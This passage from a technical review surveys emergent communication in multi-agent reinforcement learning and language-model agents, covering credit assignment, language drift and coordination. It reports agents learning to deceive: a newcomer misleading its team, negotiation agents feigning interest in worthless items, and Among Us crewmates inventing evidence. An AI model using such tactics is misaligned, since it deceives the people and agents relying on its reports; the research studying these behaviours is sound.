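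There were three tasks. In two of them, six agents had to cover the free cells of a grid, either all of them or only those on one side, and an agent earned reward for entering a cell that no one had visited. In the third, 16 agents had to reach their own goals without occupying the same cell. The table shows the average return per agent:

| Return | Covering the whole grid | Covering one side | Reaching goals |
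|---|---|---|---|
| Original team | 67.1 | 52.9 | 29.1 |
| Team, with a newcomer that sends messages | 45.6 | 34.8 | 8.9 |
| Newcomer that sends messages | 103.7 | 90.9 | 37.7 |
| Newcomer that cannot send messages | 45.5 | 27.6 | 17.8 |
| Team after retraining | 60.8 | 50.8 | 27.1 |
| Newcomer after the team's retraining | 32.9 | 10.4 | 5.6 |

Sending messages raised the newcomer's return by 112% to 229%, and the team's return fell sharply. To find out what the messages contained, Blumenkamp and Prorok trained a network on cooperative agents' messages to reconstruct what the sender had observed. When they applied it to the newcomer's messages, the reconstruction was wrong about which cells the newcomer had covered.

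This alone could mean only that the newcomer used a different code. But the researchers also found that its messages distorted the other agents' estimates of which cells the team had covered. Agents that wrongly treat an area as covered have no reason to go there, which would leave the rewards in that area for the newcomer.

Misleading messages increased the newcomer's return because the agents were competing for a limited number of cells or for space to move. The newcomer received no reward for lying or harming the team. When Blumenkamp and Prorok physically separated the agents so that they no longer competed, the newcomer's messages made no difference to any agent's return.

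The experiment gave the newcomer two advantages. The team could not adapt while the newcomer was learning to exploit it, and the training method used the team's networks to calculate how each message would change the team members' actions. An outsider that could only observe the team's behaviour would find it harder to learn such messages.

### Learning to resist misleading messages

Retraining removed the newcomer's advantage. The team recovered most of its losses, and the newcomer earned less than it had when it could not send messages. On the whole-grid task, the retrained team's return was 60.8, compared with 67.1 for the original team and 63.2 for a cooperative team trained without messages. These smaller differences are uncertain because results varied widely between episodes.

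How the team protected itself is unclear. Each agent combines its neighbours' messages into a sum or average before using them, so it cannot ignore one sender. It may have learned to recognise false messages by their content. The cooperative agents may also have changed how they encode messages so that the earlier false messages no longer matched the new encoding, much as agents from separate training runs fail to understand each other.

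A team that has learned to recognise implausible messages might resist a new liar, but a team that has only changed its code would be vulnerable once a liar learned the new code. Testing the retrained team against a second self-interested agent would help show which had happened. Blumenkamp and Prorok left training both sides together to future work, so their results do not show who would win if the self-interested agent could keep adapting.

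A designer could instead add an explicit filter, such as one that compares each report with the cells the receiver can see and gives less weight to senders that have been wrong before. This requires a channel that identifies each sender, and it works only for claims that the receiver can eventually check. A sender could also get past the filter by reporting nearby cells accurately and lying only about distant ones.

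### Rewarding influence

Another approach is to give selfish senders a separate reason to communicate. Jaques and colleagues rewarded agents for influencing others, using two games in which individual and collective interests conflict. In Harvest, agents collect apples that regrow more slowly if too few are left. In Cleanup, apples grow only if someone cleans a river, which brings the cleaner no direct reward. In both games, each agent does better in the short run by picking apples and leaving restraint or cleaning to others.

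An agent's total reward was αe + βc, where e is its reward from the game, c is its influence, and α and β are weights. For a message m, the influence is

c = Σⱼ D(p(aⱼ | m, sⱼ) ‖ p(aⱼ | sⱼ))

where the sum is over the other agents. The first probability is the chance that agent j takes action aⱼ in situation sⱼ after receiving m, and the second is the average over all the messages it might have received. D measures the difference between the two. If a receiver would clean the river half the time on average but does so 90% of the time after m, and otherwise picks apples, the influence is 0.9 log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.5), or about 0.53 bits.

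Agents that received this bonus for their messages learned faster and earned a higher collective reward for most of training in both games. In Harvest, agents with a channel but no bonus hardly learned to cooperate. The bonus also worked without a channel. In Cleanup, one agent learned to move only when going after an apple, so others could tell from its movements whether apples had appeared outside their view.

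The first version of the method needed access to other agents' networks to calculate influence. In a later version, each agent learned to predict the others' actions and estimated its own influence from those predictions. Agents trained this way beat the previous best collective rewards of 275 in Cleanup and 750 in Harvest, although the method that achieved those scores had let agents see one another's rewards.

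An agent can also influence others by lying. Noukhovitch and colleagues therefore distinguish communication from manipulation, but the influence formula does not include this distinction. Blumenkamp and Prorok's newcomer would have earned a large influence bonus while it was misleading the team.

Jaques and colleagues accept that agents can influence others harmfully through ordinary actions, but argue that a receiver should respond to a message only if doing so helps it, because it is free to ignore messages and learns its moves only from the game's reward. In support, they found that agents that were influenced more also earned more reward. Across 100 training conditions, the correlation was 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. This is suggestive, but conditions that improve learning in general could raise both influence and reward.

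The argument also depends on receivers that keep learning. In Blumenkamp and Prorok's experiment, the team of agents could not stop relying on messages while its networks were fixed, but it recovered once they could be updated again. Jaques and colleagues note that their agents met repeatedly, so a liar would have lost influence over time, and that a single encounter might not offer the same protection.

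Freedom to ignore messages can protect a receiver from lasting harm, but even a receiver that responds sensibly may gain very little from them. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's courtroom example, the prosecutor's investigation changes many verdicts, but the judge is right 70% of the time with or without it.

The bonus also changes the sender's incentives. In Cleanup, the best results came with α = 0 for messages, so senders chose messages only to gain influence, not to earn apples, though their moves were still selfish. The experiment therefore shows how a designer can get informative messages from agents in a social dilemma, but it doesn't show that selfish agents would send them without the bonus. Influence bonuses also don't always work. One failed even in Eccles and colleagues' fully cooperative digit game.

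### Rivalry between teams and between senders

Competition can be between teams rather than between a sender and a receiver. *On Emergent Communication in Competitive Multi-Agent Teams* (2020) reports that teams develop better codes when they compete with other teams. Noukhovitch and colleagues object that the teams do not compete for the same reward. In any case, the sender and receiver within each team cooperate, so the result provides little evidence about whether an agent would inform a rival.

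A receiver might also benefit from hearing two senders with opposite aims. *Timely Persuasion with Opposing Senders* (2026) analyses such a case mathematically. One sender wants to move the receiver away from its default estimate, the other wants it to stay there, and each has a limited budget for reports. The second sender would never report if it were alone, because the receiver already holds the estimate it prefers. It may report when it faces an opponent, and this can help the receiver even if the total budget stays the same.

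But competition helps the receiver only in some equilibria. At one critical budget, the senders do equally well in two equilibria, but the receiver gains from competition in only one of them, so the senders have no reason of their own to prefer that one. The analysis assumes that players already know the game, so it does not show whether learning agents would reach the better equilibrium.

### Telling unwillingness from failure to learn

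When selfish agents do not communicate, they may have reached an equilibrium in which neither would gain by starting to. Or they may have failed to find a code that would benefit both, which often happens with cooperative agents too. Low reward and meaningless messages are consistent with either explanation.

Changing only the incentives helps to separate the possible explanations for failed communication. Cao and colleagues' prosocial agents learned to use the same symbols that selfish ones ignored, and Singh and colleagues' cooperative predators kept open the same communication gates that competitors closed. These comparisons show that the channel and network can support communication. They do not fully rule out a learning problem, because conflict also reduces what agents gain from their first, barely informative messages. A useful code might exist for a selfish pair, but the learning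 signal could be too weak for them to find it.

Competitive predators communicated before reaching the prey and stopped afterwards, when further messages could only attract rivals. This timing is more informative than silence alone, because a general failure to learn would not explain why they stopped just when their incentives changed.

Noukhovitch and colleagues reran the bargaining game and found that agent A hid its proposals because this benefited it, not because it had failed to learn. When they changed the rule for ending the game, selfish agents began to communicate. This is the strongest evidence that the original result came from that game's rules, and it contradicts the broader conclusion that agents must be prosocial to learn to use free symbols.

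Other cases are ambiguous. The receivers in Lowe and colleagues' matrix games ignored informative messages, but they had little to gain by listening. Jaques and colleagues' bonus makes a code easier to find and also gives senders a new motive, so the agents without it may have failed because a code was hard to find or because senders lacked a motive to use one.

Removing the bonus once a code has formed would help settle the question. If the agents kept communicating, they had probably failed earlier because of a learning problem. If the messages gradually lost their meaning, selfish senders had no lasting reason to inform the others. Researchers could run the same test in the bargaining game by training a prosocial pair until it had a working code and then making both agents selfish.

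## Language models trained to talk to one another

Agents that start with meaningless symbols have to invent a code before they can inform or mislead anyone. A pretrained language model has already learned human language by predicting the next word in large amounts of text, so a sender and receiver that are both language models can use messages like "the goal is on the left" from the start.

This eases the joint exploration problem. In the Lewis game with two equally likely states, the sender's gradient is (q₁ − q₀)/2, where q₁ − q₀ measures how strongly the receiver responds to messages. If an untrained receiver has a difference of 0.1, the gradient is 0.05. A receiver that already interprets messages correctly 90% of the time has a difference of 0.8, so the gradient is 0.4.

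The set of possible messages is vast. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ messages of 20 tokens. A pretrained model rarely produces the nonsensical ones, so it mostly explores plausible sentences. The harder problem is credit assignment, because each token is a separate choice but the reward often comes only once, after the whole conversation. If a message contains one useful fact and one false one, a single reward makes both more likely or both less likely.

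### Negotiating in English

An early experiment used small networks that had learned English only from negotiations. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) had two agents divide a few books, hats and balls. The whole set was worth 10 points to each agent, but they valued the items differently. Both got nothing if they failed to agree. The researchers first trained a network to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people, then used reinforcement learning to improve one agent as it negotiated with another.

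The reward did not require the agents to use English, and their language diverged from it when the researchers updated both agents. The researchers therefore kept one agent fixed and trained the other on human conversations again after every four reinforcement learning updates.

Some agents also planned ahead. They drafted ten messages, simulated five continuations of each, and sent the one with the highest average score. In the table, failed negotiations count as zero points:

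| Agent | Points against the imitation agent | Points against people | Deals reached with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 | 4.7 | 76.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 | 4.3 | 67.3% |
| Imitation with planning | 7.3 | 5.2 | 72.1% |
| Reinforcement learning with planning | 8.3 | 4.6 | 57.2% |

Reinforcement learning greatly improved the agents' results against their training partner, but not against people. The trained agents tended to repeat the same demand, and people often preferred no deal to giving in.

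Some agents also learned to deceive by pretending to want an item that was worth nothing to them, then giving it up as a supposed concession. This tactic requires a shared language, because a false claim can mislead only a partner that understands it. Cao and colleagues' selfish agents could not use it because they bargained with meaningless symbols.

### Keeping the language human

Researchers call this divergence language drift. *Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (2023), a review, distinguishes three kinds. In structural drift, messages become less fluent or grammatical. In semantic drift, words lose their usual meanings. In pragmatic drift, the sender and receiver adapt to each other until they interpret a message differently than a person would.

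*Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (2020) measures structural drift by how probable a message is under a separate language model. This measure can miss semantic drift, because two agents that swapped the meanings of "red" and "blue" would still produce equally fluent sentences.

*Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019) describes an experiment with two pretrained translation agents. One translated a sentence into an intermediate language, and the other translated the result into a third language. When the first agent was rewarded only for how well the second produced the correct final translation, the intermediate language drifted dramatically. Tying the intermediate sentence to a picture of what it described helped preserve its meaning.

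A more common remedy is to penalize messages that the original model would be unlikely to write. For a message m, the training objective becomes

reward − λ log [π(m)/π₀(m)]

where π is the current model, π₀ is the original one and λ is a weight. If the original model would write a message once in 1,000 times and the current one writes it once in ten, the logarithm is about 4.6. Averaged over the current model's messages, it equals the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models. In the 2020 experiments, a model fine-tuned on reward without this penalty produced no grammatical sentences.

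To counter drift, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, periodically restarted training from a less specialised model. They copied a student agent to make a teacher, trained the teacher on the task, and then trained the student to imitate the teacher's messages. They then copied the updated student to make the next teacher. This reduced drift and improved task performance in both a Lewis game and a translation game.

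Pragmatic drift is probably the hardest kind to prevent with a KL penalty, because a private meaning can attach to a perfectly ordinary sentence.

### Cicero's planned moves

Meta avoided drift in Cicero (2022) by not training its language model on the game's reward. Cicero played Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private, make non-binding promises, and then move simultaneously. A planning component, trained partly by reinforcement learning, chose moves. The language model, trained on human games, then wrote messages to fit the planned moves, which the researchers called intents. In 40 online games, Cicero scored more than twice the human average.

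This division kept the messages natural, but Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025) point out in *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that reinforcement learning could not directly improve what Cicero wrote, and that the system needed a large number of human games.

### Training listening and speaking separately

Sarkar and colleagues trained language models with 1.5 billion parameters in what to say during a version of Among Us, without human examples of the game. Four crewmates and one imposter move through a small grid of rooms, and players see only the room they are in. The imposter tries to kill the crewmates, who win by finishing their tasks or voting the imposter out. When a crewmate reports a body, each surviving player speaks twice, and then everyone votes.

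Winning or losing gives little information about any one message, since a crewmate can vote correctly and still lose. The researchers therefore added two training signals, a listening loss and a speaking reward. Before the discussion and after each message, they asked every surviving crewmate whom it would vote for. The listening loss is −log p, where p is the probability a crewmate gives the real imposter. The speaking reward is the change in the sum of these probabilities after a message. If three crewmates each give the imposter a probability of 0.3, and a message raises two of them to 0.5, the sum rises from 0.9 to 1.3 and the speaker earns 0.4.

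The original models won fewer than 20% of games, even with 7 billion parameters. Models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning did much better, and models trained with the full method won about twice as often as those. Most of the additional gain came from the listening loss, and the speaking reward added relatively little. Agents trained only on the game's reward quickly lost the ability to identify the imposter, even when the researchers had first taught them to do it. After several rounds in which the imposters also adapted, the crewmates still won 51% to 56% of games.

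The speaking reward probably had a small effect because the models could already state their suspicions in coherent sentences but lacked the ability to judge which suspicions were right. Eccles and colleagues' small agents started without a code, and adding a training term for either speaking or listening was enough to produce large gains.

Sharing a language at the start did not prevent drift. When the KL penalty was too weak, the models soon wrote random tokens. When all the crewmates learned together, they sometimes stopped talking and voted out the only player who spoke, the imposter. This convention won nearly every game at first, but an imposter that knew about it could stay silent too. Sarkar and colleagues prevented this convention by keeping one crewmate fixed, so the others had to remain understandable to a partner that did not share their conventions.

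The crewmates also invented evidence to persuade others to vote for the real imposter. The speaking reward allows this because a false sighting that makes others more confident in the right answer is rewarded as much as a true one. Even agents with a common goal, like these crewmates, may therefore lie if the reward measures only how a message changes beliefs.

### Rewarding later answers

Other researchers have recently divided credit more finely or given it for different effects of a message. In *MAPoRL*, Park, Han and colleagues (2025) trained models to solve problems by debating. Each model answers a question, reads the others' answers and revises its own. A separate network, the verifier, estimates the probability that each answer is correct.

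An agent's reward for an answer combines that answer's score with the average score of all agents' later answers. Suppose an agent's first answer scores 0.4 and the agents average 0.8 in the second and final turn. If both turns have equal weight, the agent receives (0.4 + 0.8)/2 = 0.6 for its first answer. Every agent that answered in the first turn gets the same credit for the later improvement, whether or not its answer helped.

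Models trained on a test of logical inference also made better use of discussion on school mathematics. Over three turns, their accuracy rose from 67.7% to 72.0%, while the original models' accuracy fell from 67.7% to 64.0%. Training on mathematics also improved discussion of the inference problems. In a separate check, the trained models were no better at answering questions alone, so the gains probably came from the discussion.

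The verifier estimates whether an answer is likely to be correct, not whether each claim in an argument is true. A KL penalty discouraged drift. Park and colleagues also trained pairs of different models, but these partners learned together, so the results do not show how well an agent would work with a partner it had not trained with.

### Separating one speaker's contribution

Chaudhuri and Ghosh (2026), in *Bridging Blind Spots With Words*, studied two to six speakers that each saw a different view of a scene. A listener saw no images and had to answer a multiple-choice question from the speakers' messages. The researchers trained only the speakers, using the probability the listener assigned to the right answer as the reward.

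They compared three ways of dividing credit. Joint credit gives every speaker the same amount. Removal credit adds a bonus based on how much the reward would fall without a speaker's message. For example, if the listener gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 with all the messages and 0.5 without the first speaker's, that speaker's contribution is 0.1. Substitution credit compares a message with others that the same speaker might have sent, much like COMA's counterfactual baseline.

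The table shows results for questions that required at least one image. Speakers were supposed to use no more than 60 words, but training did not enforce the limit.

| Training | Correct answers | Words per message |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.7% | 43.5 |
| Joint credit | 34.7% | 48.6 |
| Removal credit | 35.2% | 108.0 |
| Substitution credit | 21.9% | 131.7 |
| Removal credit, with added questions that needed no images | 27.2% | 29.3 |

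A single model that saw every view scored 38.7%, so joint and removal credit closed most of the gap. Removal credit scored only slightly higher than joint credit, and its messages were more than twice as long. This lead disappeared when the researchers repeated the experiment with another model.

The last row shows free-riding. When training included questions that the listener could answer from the wording alone, speakers earned reward without contributing, so they learned to write short, uninformative messages even for questions that required their views. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, also warn that a shared final reward can encourage free-riding. Their version of removal credit often improved reasoning by pairs of models, though the gains varied across models and tests.

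Readable messages can still mislead. In one case, speakers described the same two tennis courts as blue, red and green because they saw the courts from different angles. Each description matched its speaker's view, but the listener counted four courts instead of two. The agents shared a language but had no reliable way to tell when they were referring to the same object.

The speakers kept some of their gains when the listener changed. In training, the listener chose an answer immediately, while in the tests reported above it reasoned first. But with the second model, speakers trained with removal credit did slightly worse than untrained ones on one of two test sets when the listener reasoned first. Both listeners used the same underlying model, so this was only a mild test of how well the speakers work with new partners.

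### Giving each statement its own reward

In *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) divided credit among the statements within a message. Their method, CoSIR, uses a table of ratings for four options. Each agent sees part of the table, and the team must find the option with the highest total.

A program calculates the probability that each agent should assign to the correct option, given the ratings that agent knows. An agent's surprisal is −log₂ of this probability. If a statement raises the probability from 1/4 to 1/2 for two listeners, each one's surprisal falls by one bit, so the statement is worth two bits before adjustments. Requests earn reward according to how much a truthful answer would help. The program then gives the credit for each statement to the words that express it.

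Unlike Sarkar and colleagues' speaking reward, this one depends on accuracy. A statement earns a positive information reward only if it is true and the speaker has evidence for it, and invented ratings carry an extra penalty. Agents also earn reward for choosing well and for correctly calculating totals from what they know.

Chen and colleagues tested the trained models on seven new tasks, such as combining facts from different documents. These are the average scores, out of 100:

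| Model | Original | Trained on team outcome only | CoSIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50.4 | 52.0 | 54.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 47.6 | 47.8 | 51.1 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 29.7 | 30.2 | 33.7 |

CoSIR did better than training on the outcome alone, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of credit for messages, because CoSIR also rewarded agents for using information correctly. That second reward may explain much of the gain, as the listening loss explained much of the gain in Among Us.

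On one task, training led agents to share more of their private facts for all three models tested. For the largest model, the share rose from 68.5% to 74.3%. Across three tasks, the proportion of conversations in which agents ignored teammates' input fell from 26.3% to 22.8%, but agents still often repeated steps. The tests used new tasks, but every agent in a team was still a copy of the same model.

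### Making confidence informative

Researchers can check each statement only in a task where they know every fact. Eisenstein, Aghajani and colleagues (2025), in *Don't lie to your friends*, instead designed a task in which agents benefit from being honest about what they know. One agent passes a question to two helpers, who can each search a different collection of documents. A helper can answer confidently or mark its answer as uncertain. All the agents share a reward for a correct final answer, minus a small penalty for each search.

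In a simplified version, the helpers either search and answer confidently or guess and mark the guess as uncertain. The asker chooses the more confident answer, or picks at random if both are equally confident. Suppose one helper is right 90% of the time after searching, the other 40%, and either is right 30% of the time when guessing. If a search reduces the searcher's reward by 0.05, the only stable outcome in which neither helper randomises is for the better-informed one to search and the other to guess. The asker can then tell from the helpers' confidence which answer to trust. If the two search tools are equally good, either helper could be the one to search, and the pair has to coordinate.

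Eisenstein and colleagues trained one model to play every role by repeatedly fine-tuning it on successful conversations. The model got better at deciding when to search and at expressing uncertainty, including when it worked alone on new sets of questions. The researchers reduced the influence of lucky guesses by first finding sequences of actions that worked well on average. This kind of selection may matter, because accuracy fell when Park and colleagues simply fine-tuned models on the best tenth of their debates.

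### Models that only receive instructions

In many systems described as conversations between language models, researchers prompt existing models to talk without changing their parameters. These systems show what a shared language provides without joint training.

*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could agree on the meaning of a new signal. In one game, Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. Alice can switch a light on or off without losing points, or give up 5 points to let Bob see the animal. A correct guess earns the team 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Without an agreed code, Bob is as likely to misread the light as to read it correctly, so the expected score is 0. Revealing the animal guarantees a score of 5.

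The light is an arbitrary symbol, so speaking the same language does not settle what it means. Gemini 3 Pro treated "on" as meaning a cat, while in one game GPT-5.2 took it to mean a dog, and both described their choice as the natural one. Some smaller models chose the safe option more often. Among newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol chose it far less often than GPT-5.2. Giving the models shared general principles for coordination helped.

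The evidence is more encouraging when agents can rely on familiar knowledge. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026), when two different language models played the card game Hanabi together, they scored between what each model scored with copies of itself. Traditional reinforcement learning agents usually do much worse with partners they didn't train with. The comparison is preliminary because it involved only one pair of models.

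Dialogue can also hurt performance. *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue* (2026) reports that dialogue reduced conflicts between agents but made them less successful, because the agents mentioned objects that neither had observed and then planned around those objects. Prompted models also adapt little to a particular partner. In *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026), people shortened their descriptions of an object by the second mention, while pairs of GPT-5 agents kept using long ones.

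### Which limits have eased

Pretraining largely removes the need to invent a basic code, which was often the hardest step for agents that started with meaningless symbols. It also makes messages readable at the start of training, although reinforcement learning can undo this. Limited channel capacity is also less of a problem. When Chaudhuri and Ghosh sampled eight sets of messages per question and kept the best, accuracy reached 58.9%. Some of that gain must come from lucky guesses, because they used the correct answer to choose the best set. Still, the result suggests that speakers could often send more useful messages than they do.

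There has been less progress on credit assignment. CoSIR, the most precise method, requires a task in which a program can calculate the value of every fact. Training on Among Us requires the researchers to know who the imposter is. In open-ended work, nobody may know which sentence helped or whether it was true. The training experiments used models with about nine billion parameters or fewer, so larger models may behave differently.

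Working with new partners is the least tested of these abilities. Most tests of jointly trained models changed the task or the opponents, but the teammates were copies of one model or had trained together. Pairing agents from separate training runs, as Chauhan and Bera did with their drones and ground vehicles, would show whether training had improved the agents' use of ordinary English or produced a private code that only looks like English.
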